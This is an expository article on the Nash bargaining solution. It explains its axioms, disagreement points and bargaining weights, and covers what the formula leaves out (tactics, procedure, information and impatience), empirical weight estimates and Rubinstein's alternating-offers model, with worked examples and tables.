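# What the Nash bargaining solution leaves out: tactics, procedure, information and impatience in bargaining

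## The Nash bargaining solution, its disagreement point and its weight

The Nash bargaining solution is a formula in game theory for how two parties divide the gain from an agreement that neither could have without the other. John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived it from a few conditions on what rational bargainers would settle for. Economists now commonly assume it in applied work. According to the economist Philipp Peitler, typical cases are the prices that suppliers negotiate with the firms they supply, the wages that firms negotiate with unions, and the terms between health insurers and care providers. The formula has three inputs: the agreements open to the parties, what each party gets if they never agree, and, in its general version, a weight for each party. It leaves out tactics, the rules of negotiation, private knowledge and the cost of delay.

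Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that economists before Nash tended to think the bare facts of a negotiation did not settle its outcome, which also depended on a vague "bargaining ability". Nash removed that factor by assuming two highly rational, equally skilled bargainers who fully know each other's tastes. His solution can be read as a forecast of what such people will agree, or as a recommendation an arbitrator might make to them. Nash meant it as a forecast, according to Kıbrıs (2008) in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, and on that reading it should be judged by how well it describes real negotiations.

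### Utility, the feasible set and the disagreement point

Nash measured the value of an outcome to each party in von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, a numerical scale that an observer can construct from a person's choices between gambles. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. If the person is indifferent between getting a middling outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the middling outcome has utility 0.7. The utility of any gamble is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, so doubling all of a person's utilities or adding 5 to them doesn't change the preferences they describe. For the same reason, it is meaningless to say that one person's 3 is more than another person's 2.

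Each possible agreement gives a pair of utilities, one for each player, which can be plotted as a point on a graph. These points make up the feasible set. Nash assumed that the set is bounded and convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The parties can always make the set convex by agreeing to gamble between agreements. Kıbrıs's example is a couple who cannot decide between the park and the cinema and toss a coin. Each person's utility from the toss is halfway between their utilities from the two outings.

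The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the players receive if they never agree. Either player can bring it about alone by refusing every proposal. There must be some agreement that both players prefer to it, or they would have nothing to bargain over. The surplus is their total gain from agreeing, compared with the disagreement point.

In the simplest case, players 1 and 2 divide 100 units of money, and each player's utility is the number of units they receive. The feasible set is then the triangle of all pairs of non-negative amounts that add up to 100 or less. If both get nothing without an agreement, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the surplus is 100.

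### Nash's axioms and the product of gains

A bargaining solution, as Muthoo (1999), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution*, defines it, is a formula that determines a unique outcome for every bargaining situation in some class. Nash wrote down properties that such a formula ought to have, or axioms, and then proved that only one formula has them all. In the usual modern statement there are four:

- Efficiency: the players do not settle on an agreement if another one would make both of them better off.
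- Symmetry: if nothing in the feasible set or the disagreement point distinguishes the players, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: a change in the zero or the unit of a player's utility does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the players would choose some agreement from a large set, and other agreements then become unavailable, they still choose it.

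Nash did not list scale invariance among his numbered conditions because he had already built it into the utilities. He described symmetry as expressing equal bargaining skill.

The only solution that satisfies all four is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over disagreement. If u₁ and u₂ are the utilities from an agreement and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs, the players choose the agreement that makes

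(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible, among those that leave neither worse off than disagreement.

The proof starts by setting both disagreement payoffs to zero and choosing the units of utility so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If there were one, convexity would make every point on the line between it and (1, 1) feasible, and some of those points would have a product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the players to choose (1, 1) in that larger set. The original set also contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives they choose (1, 1) there too.

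Nash illustrated the formula with barter. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and value them differently. Jack's pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Under the solution, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up 8 and receives 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The product of the gains is 60. If Jack also gave up his hat, which each of them values at 2, the gains would be 14 and 3 and the product only 42. The gains of 12 and 5 do not show that Bill did better than Jack, because the two men's scales have no common unit.

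Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that Nash's result still holds if one replaces the efficiency axiom with individual rationality, which requires roughly that each player gain by agreeing. Most of the dispute has been over another axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a rule caps player 1's receipts at 60 of the 100 units. Under Nash's axiom the cap makes no difference, because the 50:50 division is still available. A critic can reply that the cap should matter because it rules out the best outcomes player 1 could have got. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival solution that makes the players' gains proportional to the most each could get. With the cap, those maxima are 60 and 100, so player 1 receives 37.5 units instead of 50. Nash's solution is still the more widely used of the two.

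### The disagreement payoff and the bargaining weight

When two players with linear utilities and disagreement payoffs of zero divide 100 units, the Nash product is x(100 − x), where x is player 1's amount. It reaches its maximum of 2,500 at x = 50. A 60:40 division would give 2,400.

If player 1 instead receives 20 units when there is no agreement, while player 2 still receives nothing, the product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 60. The players divide the 100 units 60:40, but they still share the surplus equally because it is now 80 and each gains 40. A better fallback therefore raises a player's payoff by half of the improvement, at the other player's expense. Housman (2025), in *The Bargaining Problem*, sets students a similar task, in which pairs have four minutes to divide $10 and a bag of chocolate, and player A gets $4 if they fail. Without the chocolate, and with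 utility measured in dollars, the Nash solution is $7 for A and $3 for B.

The equal sharing of the surplus comes from the symmetry axiom. Without that axiom, the other three no longer determine a single solution but a family of them, as Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, sets out. In each member of the family the players maximise

(u₁ − d₁)ʷ × (u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ʷ

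where w, a number between 0 and 1, is player 1's bargaining weight and 1 − w is player 2's. At w = ½ this is Nash's original solution. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, trace the general form to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972, with a simpler derivation by Kalai in 1977.

When the players divide a fixed sum and count utility in money, a player's weight is its share of the surplus. Player 1, with weight w, receives its disagreement payoff plus w times the surplus. If its weight is 0.7, its disagreement payoff is 20 and the surplus is 80, player 1 receives 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76 and player 2 receives 24.

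Economists usually call the weight "bargaining power". The axioms don't determine its value, so whoever applies the formula has to choose it. Anbarci and Sun describe the choices made in search theory, which studies how workers find jobs and buyers find sellers. Early models gave both sides equal weights, and many later ones let the weights differ. At the extreme, a firm that posts a take-it-or-leave-it wage gets the same result as a firm with a weight of 1.

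### Attitudes to risk

So far each player has valued every unit equally. A risk-averse player prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average, which is usually represented by a utility curve that flattens as the amount rises. Suppose player 2's utility is the square root of the units received. A coin toss between nothing and 100 units has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, which is also the utility of 25 guaranteed units. A player with linear utility would value the same toss at 50 units.

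With equal weights and disagreement payoffs of zero, the product is now x√(100 − x), which is largest at x = 66⅔, so player 1 gets two thirds. Moving one unit from player 2 to player 1, starting from 50:50, raises player 1's utility by 2 per cent but lowers player 2's by only about 1 per cent, because a small percentage change in an amount changes its square root by about half that percentage. The product therefore rises, and it keeps rising until player 1 has twice as much as player 2. Kıbrıs gets the same fractions in a stylised negotiation over the tariff that a candidate country will charge on imports from the European Union. When the candidate's utility changes from linear to square root, the tariff falls from ½ to ⅓ on a scale from 0 to 1. If the Union's utility becomes a square root as well, the tariff returns to ½.

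A weight of two thirds for player 1 and linear utilities for both players would have produced the same division. Someone who saw only the final amounts could not tell whether player 2 was cautious or had a low weight.

The table applies the formula to some further combinations.

| Player 1's weight | Disagreement payoffs | Player 2's utility | Division of the 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 and 0 | linear | 60 : 40 |
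| 0.5 | 20 and 0 | square root | 73.3 : 26.7 |
| 0.7 | 0 and 0 | linear | 70 : 30 |
| 0.7 | 0 and 0 | square root | 82.4 : 17.6 |

The often-quoted result that risk aversion hurts a bargainer can fail when the agreement is itself a gamble that might leave the player worse off than no agreement, as with a building contract that could lose money. A more risk-averse player needs better terms before signing such an agreement, and Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, worked out when this makes risk aversion an advantage.

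Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, raise the more basic question of why player 2's dislike of gambles should affect a division of 66⅔ to 33⅓, which involves no chance. Alvin Roth's answer was that each player faces "strategic risk", since it cannot be sure what the other will do and the talks might fail. Volij and Winter object that the model does not include the probabilities of such a failure. They then redo the analysis with Menahem Yaari's theory of choice, in which people value money linearly and express their caution by distorting probabilities. Under this theory, the degree of risk aversion has no effect on the division between two risk-averse players. The standard result therefore seems to depend on ordinary utility theory's use of a single curve to represent both how a person feels about risk and how quickly extra money loses its value.

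Either way, Nash's framework includes attitudes to risk. They shape the utilities and therefore the feasible set, so a theorist can model a cautious bargainer without adding anything to the solution.

### Three terms from the theory of strategic bargaining

Some models follow a negotiation move by move. In the alternating-offers model, for example, the players take turns proposing a split. Describing these models requires some more terms.

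A discount factor is the value today of one unit received a period later. With a factor of 0.9, a player values 100 units next period at 90 units now. The discount rate r measures how fast value falls with delay. The factor equals e⁻ʳ, so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 0.105. A more patient player has a higher factor and a lower rate.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own plan at any point the game might reach, including points it never does reach. Selten introduced the idea, which rules out empty threats in bargaining. Suppose player 1 vows to refuse anything under 90, and player 2 then makes a last offer of 60. Player 1 would rather have 60 than nothing, so player 2 can treat the vow as what Binmore and colleagues call "mere bombast".

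Private information is something relevant that one party knows and the other does not, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. Nash excluded it by assuming that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Selten, found a way to analyse games without that assumption because, he said, "in real life, people very seldom have full knowledge" of their rivals (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1994).

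## Why tactics, procedure, information and impatience are not in the solution

Suppose two pairs of players each have 100 units to divide. Each player's utility equals the number of units they receive, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. The first pair trade offers for as long as they like. In the second pair, player 1 makes all the offers, is in no hurry, and knows that player 2 needs money by Friday. Most people would expect player 1 to do better in the second negotiation. The Nash solution gives each player 50 units in both negotiations, because the feasible set and the disagreement point are the same.

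Nash's setup leaves out tactics, procedure, information and impatience before any axiom is applied. As Kıbrıs explains, two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point count as a single problem in Nash's model, however different they are physically. A bargaining solution is a function, so it must give both negotiations the same outcome. Economists call this property welfarism, and some have criticised cooperative game theory for it. Every rule in Kıbrıs's survey has the property, including the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so switching between these rules would not bring the missing factors in.

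Muthoo (1999), in *Bargaining Theory with Applications*, lists four forces that may influence a negotiation without seeming to affect either input to the Nash solution: the bargainers' tactics, the procedure, the information each side has, and their discount rates. If a player vows to refuse anything under 70, the two players could still sign a 60:40 division, and the same is true if a rule sets who speaks first. Player 1's tastes are the same whether or not player 2 knows them. A discount rate affects only later payments, so the payoffs from an immediate agreement are the same at any rate. The book has separate chapters on procedures, commitment tactics and asymmetric information.

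In practice, some of what the solution leaves out can enter through its inputs. If player 1 must pay a fine for breaking the vow, some agreements become worth less to player 1, and a modeller could redraw the feasible set. A union's strike fund makes a deadlock easier to bear, so a modeller might raise the union's disagreement payoff. But the modeller has to decide how the fine or the fund changes the inputs, because Nash's formula doesn't specify how.

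### What Nash assumed away

Nash excluded private information by assuming that the bargainers know each other's tastes. He also assumed that they are highly rational and equally skilled, which leaves little room for tactics, since neither can outwit the other.

Nash did not need a separate assumption to exclude procedure and impatience, because his model has no sequence of offers and no loss from waiting. His players choose between "anticipations", which are expectations about outcomes, such as a half chance of a Buick and a half chance of a Cadillac. Because they are rational, they "would simply agree" to the one given by the solution.

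Leaving out time is odd, because the cost of delay is one of the main reasons people stop haggling. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of Aruna, who would sell her house for as little as £50,000, and Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000. If haggling cost them nothing, Aruna could demand £69,000 and Mohan could offer £51,000 for ever. With money as utility and no other buyers or houses, Nash's solution puts the price at £60,000, but it doesn't explain how they reach it. In the model, they compare each price with permanent disagreement, but nothing determines when a disagreement becomes permanent.

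### The Nash programme

Nash thought the process of negotiation mattered, but he wanted to study it separately from the solution and check that the two analyses agreed. His solution belongs to cooperative game theory, which deals with the agreements people would reach if they could make binding contracts and does not specify how they reach them. In non-cooperative theory, the theorist specifies every move, who makes it and what that player knows at the time, and then looks for an equilibrium.

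*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) ends with a short description of how to connect cooperative and non-cooperative games. The theorist builds a model of the talks in which "the steps of negotiation become moves in a larger non-cooperative game", and the equilibrium of that larger game gives the value of the cooperative one. The remaining task is to find a convincing model of the negotiation. Economists now call this project the Nash programme.

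Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had already derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In the version published in 1953, which Binmore and colleagues quote, he wrote that the two approaches are complementary and that each helps to justify the other. He also conceded that "one cannot represent all possible bargaining devices as moves in the noncooperative game". The theorist has to simplify the talks but still let each participant use the essential strengths of its position.

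The bargaining stage of Nash's own game shows how the programme works. Both players write down a demand at the same time. If the demands fit within the 100 units, each player gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Demands of 50 and 50 form an equilibrium because neither player could gain by changing only its own demand, but so do demands of 70 and 30, or of 99 and 1.

Nash narrowed these down by making the players slightly unsure how much there is to divide, so that the chance of a clash rises smoothly with the total demanded. If the demands are 70 and 30, asking for one more unit would increase player 2's prize by a thirtieth but player 1's by only a seventieth, and the added risk of a clash is the same either way. If that risk is just large enough to stop player 2 from asking for more, player 1 would do better by asking for less. Only a pair of equal demands gives neither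 player a reason to change. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the demands approach 50 each, which is the Nash solution.

Peitler notes that theorists have since found several other procedures that lead to the same formula. Anbarci and Sun describe a procedure based on a sequential version of the demand game. It covers both the symmetric solution and the asymmetric ones.

These results support the formula only for the procedures they model, and other procedures produce different outcomes. When one party makes all the offers, for example, the standard models give that party all the bargaining power, even though the feasible set and the disagreement point are the same. The programme therefore supports using Nash's solution in some negotiations and shows that it would be wrong in others.

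### The bargaining weight as a residual

The general version of the formula arguably covers the missing forces already, because the economist can give player 1 a higher bargaining weight if player 1 is more patient, better informed or a better tactician.

The trouble is that a weight can be found for almost any result. Suppose the players count utility in money and divide 100 units so that player 1 gets x. If both do better than their disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂, the weight

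w = (x − d₁) / (100 − d₁ − d₂)

reproduces the division exactly. It is just player 1's share of the surplus under another name.

The same is true with curved utilities. Let g₁ and g₂ be the players' gains in utility, and let k be the utility that player 2 would lose for each small unit of utility passed to player 1. The weight on player 1 that fits the agreement is kg₁ / (kg₁ + g₂), which lies between 0 and 1 whenever both gains and k are positive. So no single efficient agreement that both players prefer to disagreement can contradict the asymmetric Nash solution.

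Any mistake the economist makes about the other inputs also distorts the fitted weight. The table shows which weight fits a 70:30 division under different assumptions. Player 1's utility is linear throughout.

| Assumed disagreement payoffs | Assumed utility of player 2 | Player 1's fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | linear | 0.70 |
| 20 and 0 | linear | 0.63 |
| 40 and 0 | linear | 0.50 |
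| 0 and 20 | linear | 0.88 |
| 0 and 0 | square root | 0.54 |

An economist who overlooked player 1's fallback of 40 units would find a weight of 0.7 and might credit player 1 with great skill, even though the players shared the surplus equally.

The formula makes a prediction only if the economist keeps the weight fixed from one negotiation to the next. With a weight of 0.7 and disagreement payoffs of zero, the same two players should divide 200 units 140 to 60. If they don't, either the weight has changed or another input was wrong.

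Some outcomes don't fit any weight. Suppose the players settle on 70:30 after a strike that reduces the value of each share by a tenth, leaving them with 63 and 27. Payoffs add up to 100 under every weight, so no weight produces this result. An economist could reduce the total to 90 and fit a weight of 0.7, but this takes the loss as given instead of explaining it. The same problem arises when the players fail to agree and both get nothing. Muthoo gives strikes and wars as examples of costly delay, and names commitment tactics and incomplete information as main causes.

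In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics similarly object that a player's strength in an open conflict influences the disagreement point, but standard theory does not connect it with the weight that divides the surplus. In their example, two siblings dispute an inheritance. With the inheritance scaled to 100 units, a legal fight would waste 70, leaving 20 for the sibling with the more influential lawyer and 10 for the other. Nash's symmetric solution splits the 70 units saved equally, so the siblings get 55 and 45.

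Esteban and Sákovics argue that the stronger sibling's advantage should carry over. Once the siblings have agreed on at least 20 and 10, they still have 70 to divide. A fight over that would again give them 20 and 10, so they can now agree on at least 40 and 20. Repeating the argument takes them to 66⅔:33⅓, which is the asymmetric Nash solution with a weight of two thirds. Here the weight has an explanation, but it depends on assuming that strength in the conflict is the only source of bargaining power, which leaves no role for patience or the order of offers.

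### Three causes of a 70:30 division

Suppose an economist sees a 70:30 division of 100 units, with linear utilities and disagreement payoffs of zero, and fits a bargaining weight of 0.7. That weight could have at least three different explanations.

- Patience: the players alternate offers with very little time between them, and player 1's discount rate is 3 per cent a year against player 2's 7 per cent. Player 1's share is then 7/(3 + 7), by a result that Binmore and colleagues report.
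- The right to propose: the players are equally patient, but a lottery picks who makes each offer, and player 1 has a 70 per cent chance of being picked.
- Commitment: the players are equally patient and make offers equally often, but player 1 has made it impossible for itself to accept less than 70. Player 2 prefers 30 to nothing.

A new rule could give both players an equal chance to make each offer. A cheap loan could make player 2 as patient as player 1. A court could declare player 1's commitment void. The table shows what player 1 would then receive in standard models if offers follow each other quickly.

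| Cause of the 70:30 division | Equal chance to propose | Equal patience | Commitment void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Right to propose | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Commitment | 70 | 70 | 50 |

An economist who kept the weight at 0.7 would predict 70 in every cell and be wrong in three of them. The economist couldn't tell which three from the original division alone, and would need to know how the players negotiated or see what happened when something changed.

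### Weights estimated from negotiated prices

Economists have nevertheless estimated weights from real prices. Grennan (2014), in *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage*, studied coronary stents, small metal tubes that hold open a blocked heart artery. Hospitals negotiate prices directly with each manufacturer, and they pay different amounts for the same stent. In September 2005, the average price of one drug-eluting stent, a newer and more expensive kind, was $2,508, with a standard deviation across hospitals of $317. Grennan had monthly prices and quantities for 96 American hospitals from January 2004 to June 2007, about 10,000 observations.

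The first step was to estimate demand. From the stents doctors chose as prices and available products changed, Grennan worked out how much value each stent added at each hospital, compared with the alternatives. The second step was to estimate the manufacturers' costs and find the weight that made the bargaining model match each price. In simplified form:

price = cost + weight × added value

One older bare-metal stent had an average price of $1,006, an estimated cost of $34 and an estimated added value of $2,980, so its manufacturer captured about a third of the added value. Manufacturers' average bargaining weights ranged from 0.31 to 0.36 across the products on sale that month, so most of the value went to hospitals, doctors and patients.

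Hospitals differed both in how much they valued a stent and in the bargaining weights that fitted their prices. To compare these differences, Grennan took logarithms, which turn the product of weight and added value into a sum, and measured how much each part varied between hospitals. On average across products, differences in the weights accounted for 79 per cent of the combined variation, so two hospitals that valued a stent equally could pay quite different prices.

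Grennan calls these weights "bargaining ability", but acknowledges that they have to account for all the price variation that demand does not explain, so they could be just "a measure of our ignorance". Grennan gives several reasons for thinking they are more than this. The demand model lets each hospital have its own taste for each stent and includes a separate error term, so the weights are unlikely to consist only of badly measured demand. Much of the variation is also specific to particular firms, and the weights change over time in a way that suggests firms learn to negotiate.

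This is decent evidence that the weights reflect something lasting about the firms, but weaker evidence that they reflect skill. A hospital that can easily wait, or whose purchasing rules forbid it to pay above a set price, would also get good terms year after year. Grennan's model also includes no private information, so if a manufacturer misjudges how much a hospital's doctors like its stent, any effect on the price will show up in the weight. Grennan mentions staff changes, incentives within the organisation and chance as other possible reasons for a weight to change.

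### The case for a simple formula

The formula is still useful. Binmore and colleagues, who have done much to develop explicit bargaining games, defend it on practical grounds. Real negotiators seldom follow the exact procedures that theorists study. Even a well-chosen game may be too cumbersome for a larger model of, say, a labour market, where the economist needs a short rule for calculating a wage from a few numbers. Cooperative theory supplies such rules, and explicit games can help the economist choose between them and set their inputs. If the parties settle mainly because they are impatient, for instance, the economist should use their discount rates to set the bargaining weight. Harsanyi and Selten also extended Nash's approach to cover private information.

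The formula works best when the change being studied affects one of its inputs. Gowrisankaran, Nevo and Town (2013), in *Mergers When Prices are Negotiated*, estimated a model of bargaining between hospitals and managed care organisations, a type of American health insurer, and used it to evaluate hospital mergers. A merger can change what an insurer loses if the talks fail.

Suppose an insurer's network is worth 100 units with two hospitals, 80 with one and nothing with neither. Treatment costs nothing and all the bargaining weights are equal. If the hospitals negotiate separately, each taking the other's contract as settled, each adds 20 to the network's value and receives half of that, 10. If they merge and negotiate as one, the insurer would lose the whole 100 without a deal, so the merged hospital receives 50, compared with a total of 20 before the merger.

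The economist can calculate this without knowing why the weights are equal, provided the merger doesn't change them. But it might change them if, for example, the merged hospital became large enough to post its prices and refuse to negotiate. The merger would then have changed the procedure as well as the disagreement point, and the economist would need to model both.

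## How impatience sets the split in the alternating-offers model

Aruna and Mohan can haggle over the house for ever because they lose nothing by haggling. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied what happens when players lose by delaying. Two players take turns to propose a division, and each values a payment less the later it comes. When payoffs are counted in money, these assumptions determine a single division.

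The Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl had studied the same procedure since 1967. Unlike Rubinstein's game, Ståhl's games had either a last round or a date at which one player would rather give in than continue, as Binmore and colleagues explain in their 1989 survey. The theorist could therefore start at that point and work backwards.

### The game and its equilibrium

Player 1 proposes a division of the 100 units. Player 2 either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses. After a refusal, one period passes and player 2 makes a proposal, which player 1 accepts or refuses, and so on without limit. A refused offer no longer binds the player who made it. The players have discount factors δ₁ and δ₂, and each knows the other's. If they never agree, both get nothing.

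The game looks the same every time player 1 proposes, no matter how many offers have failed. So suppose each player makes the same proposal every time. Let x be the amount player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the amount player 2 keeps when it proposes.

Player 1 should offer just enough to stop player 2 from refusing. A refusal would bring player 2 the amount y one period later, which is worth δ₂y now. So

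100 − x = δ₂y

When player 2 proposes, the same reasoning gives

100 − y = δ₁x

Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's amount:

x = 100 × (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

With discount factors of 0.9 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, x is 100 × 0.2/0.28 = 71.4 and y is 35.7. Player 2 accepts 28.6 because waiting for 35.7 is worth 0.8 × 35.7 = 28.6 today. If player 1 demanded 75, player 2 would refuse, and player 1 would get 64.3 a period later, worth 57.9 today. If player 1 demanded 70, player 2 would accept, but player 1 would get 1.4 units less than it could have.

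A more patient player gets a larger share because refusing an offer and waiting hurts them less. If player 2's discount factor rose from 0.8 to 0.9, player 1 would get 52.6 instead of 71.4, and if it fell to 0.5, player 1 would get 90.9. The 52.6 is above half only because the rules let player 1 make the first offer, an effect covered in a later section.

The factors don't have to stay constant over time. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) proved that there is a single equilibrium, with immediate agreement, for much more general patterns of impatience. For example, a player might care a great deal about a one-week delay now but little about an extra week next year. The main requirement is that the players do not change their minds between rounds about how to trade off money and time.

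### Why there is no other equilibrium

The calculation assumed that the players always repeat the same proposals. Rubinstein proved that dropping this assumption allows no other equilibria, such as one in which a player demands more after each refusal. Shaked and Sutton (1984) gave another proof in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Binmore and colleagues find it especially useful because theorists can adapt it to other games.

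The proof compares the best and worst results a player could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let m be the least player 1 could get when proposing first, and M the most player 2 could get when proposing first.

- If player 2 refuses player 1's offer, it gets at most M next period, worth δ₂M now. It therefore accepts anything above δ₂M, so m is at least 100 − δ₂M.
- If player 1 refuses player 2's offer, it can get at least m next period, worth δ₁m now. That leaves no more than 100 − δ₁m for player 2, so M is at most 100 − δ₁m.

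Together these show that m is at least 100(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), or 71.4 in the example. The same argument with "least" and "most" exchanged shows that player 1 can get at most 71.4.

The limits on player 1's share converge step by step. Player 2 can get at most 100 by proposing next period, which is worth 80 now, so player 1 is sure of at least 20. When player 2 proposes, it must therefore offer player 1 at least 0.9 × 20 = 18, which leaves at most 82 for itself. That is worth 65.6 now, which raises player 1's guaranteed amount to 34.4. Repeating the argument raises it to 44.8, then 52.2, and so on towards 71.4. Meanwhile, the most player 1 could get falls from 100 to 92, then 86.2, then 82.1, towards the same figure.

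The argument relies on subgame perfection, which rules out empty threats. As Kim and colleagues note, if each player's plan only has to be a best reply to the other's, any immediate division is an equilibrium, however impatient the players are. For example, a plan by player 2 to refuse anything under 60 could support one such division, but the threat is empty because player 2 would accept 50 rather than wait a period for 35.7.

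The players agree immediately because waiting would waste value they could share, but the losses they would suffer by waiting still determine the division. If they waited one period in the example, player 1 would get 64.3 and player 2 would get 35.7. Those amounts are worth 57.9 and 28.6 today, or 86.4 in total, so the delay would destroy 13.6 units. Player 1 instead offers player 2 the same 28.6 now and keeps the 13.6 units, for a total of 71.4.

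### Faster offers and the limiting share

Binmore and colleagues discuss two objections to the game. One is that the first proposer has an advantage. The other is that a player who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait a whole period before making a counteroffer. Both objections matter less when the period is short.

Suppose the players are as impatient as before but make offers more often. A discount factor of 0.8 for a whole period becomes √0.8, or about 0.894, for half a period. The table shows what player 1 receives.

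| Time between offers | Player 1 proposes first | Player 2 proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| 1/2 period | 69.7 | 66.1 |
| 1/10 period | 68.3 | 67.6 |
| 1/100 period | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| Limit | 67.9 | 67.9 |

To find the limit, write each factor as e⁻ʳᵗ, where r is the player's discount rate and t is the time between offers. When t is small, 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ is very close to rt. Player 1's share, (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), therefore approaches

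r₂t / (r₁t + r₂t) = r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

Factors of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to rates of 0.105 and 0.223, which give a share of 0.679.

The split depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Rates of 1 and 2 per cent a year lead to the same 66.7:33.3 division as rates of 10 and 20 per cent. Two players who both hardly mind waiting can therefore get very unequal amounts. Two equally impatient players divide the 100 units equally, however high their common rate.

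### The link with the Nash solution

The limiting division is also an asymmetric Nash solution, with disagreement payoffs of zero and a bargaining weight for player 1 of r₂/(r₁ + r₂). Discount rates can determine this weight because the equilibrium approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible, as Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*.

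The reason is visible in the two indifference conditions, and it holds for curved utilities too. Let u₁ and u₂ be the players' utilities from player 1's proposal, and v₁ and v₂ their utilities from player 2's. Each player is indifferent between accepting the other's proposal now and making its own after a time t, so

v₁ = e^(−r₁t) × u₁ and u₂ = e^(−r₂t) × v₂

If each player's weight is proportional to 1/r, the weighted Nash product can be written as u₁^(1/r₁) × u₂^(1/r₂) for player 1's proposal and v₁^(1/r₁) × v₂^(1/r₂) for player 2's. Going from player 1's proposal to player 2's multiplies the first term by e⁻ᵗ and the second by eᵗ, so the product stays the same. Along the edge of the feasible set, the product rises to a single peak and then falls. The two proposals must therefore lie on opposite sides of the peak, and both approach it as t shrinks.

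In the example, the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.679 and 0.321. The weighted product is 53.2 at both 71.4:28.6 and 64.3:35.7, and reaches its maximum of 53.4 at 67.9:32.1.

The result looks asymmetric only because of how the example measures utility. Utilities in this game describe choices between amounts received at different times, such as 50 now or 60 next period, not choices between gambles. Raising all of player 2's utilities to the same power leaves those choices unchanged. Player 2 values an amount a received after n periods at a × 0.8ⁿ. Raising this to the power 0.472 gives a^0.472 × 0.9ⁿ.

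Player 2 now has the same discount factor as player 1 but a utility curve that flattens as the amount rises. The symmetric Nash solution applies, and its product, x × (100 − x)^0.472, is again largest at x = 67.9. The same impatience can therefore appear either as a low bargaining weight or as a curved utility function. An economist who takes a weight from this model has to use the utility scale that goes with it.

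### The risk that talks break down

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky also studied a game in which the players don't mind waiting but fear that the talks will collapse. After each refusal, some outside event ends the negotiation for good with probability p, and the players receive breakdown payoffs b₁ and b₂. For example, another family might buy Aruna's house.

The indifference conditions keep their form, with 1 − p in place of the discount factors and gains over the breakdown payoffs in place of the amounts:

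(100 − x) − b₂ = (1 − p)(y − b₂)

(100 − y) − b₁ = (1 − p)(x − b₁)

If p is 0.1 and the breakdown payoffs are 20 and 0, player 1 gets 62.1 when it proposes first. As p shrinks towards zero, this payoff approaches 60, which is what player 1 gets in Nash's symmetric solution with the disagreement point at (20, 0). The weights are equal because both players face the same risk of breakdown.

A player who refuses an offer in this game risks a breakdown, so the utilities have to be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, as in Nash's model. If the breakdown payoffs were both zero and player 2's utility were the square root of the amount it receives, player 1 would get two thirds in the limit, as in the first section. The game includes a probability of failure, which Volij and Winter complain is missing from Nash's model. In equilibrium, though, player 2 accepts the first offer, so the players never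 run that risk.

When both players have linear utility, have the same discount factor and get nothing if they never agree, the game with discounting is equivalent to the game with a risk of breakdown. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that one can then read the discount rate as a chance of breakdown.

### Impatience and breakdown together

Many negotiators both dislike waiting and worry that the talks will collapse. In the 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues give a rule for this case when offers are rapid. Let L be the breakdown rate, so that the chance of breakdown in a short time t is about Lt.

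The disagreement payoff is what a player would get on average if both sides refused everything. The player would receive b at some random future date, and with a discount rate of r the average present value of that payment is

Lb / (L + r)

Delay reduces the value of any gain above this amount, because the player has to wait for it and the talks might collapse first. The value therefore falls at the combined rate L + r, so the player's weight is proportional to 1/(L + r). With impatience alone, the weight was proportional to 1/r.

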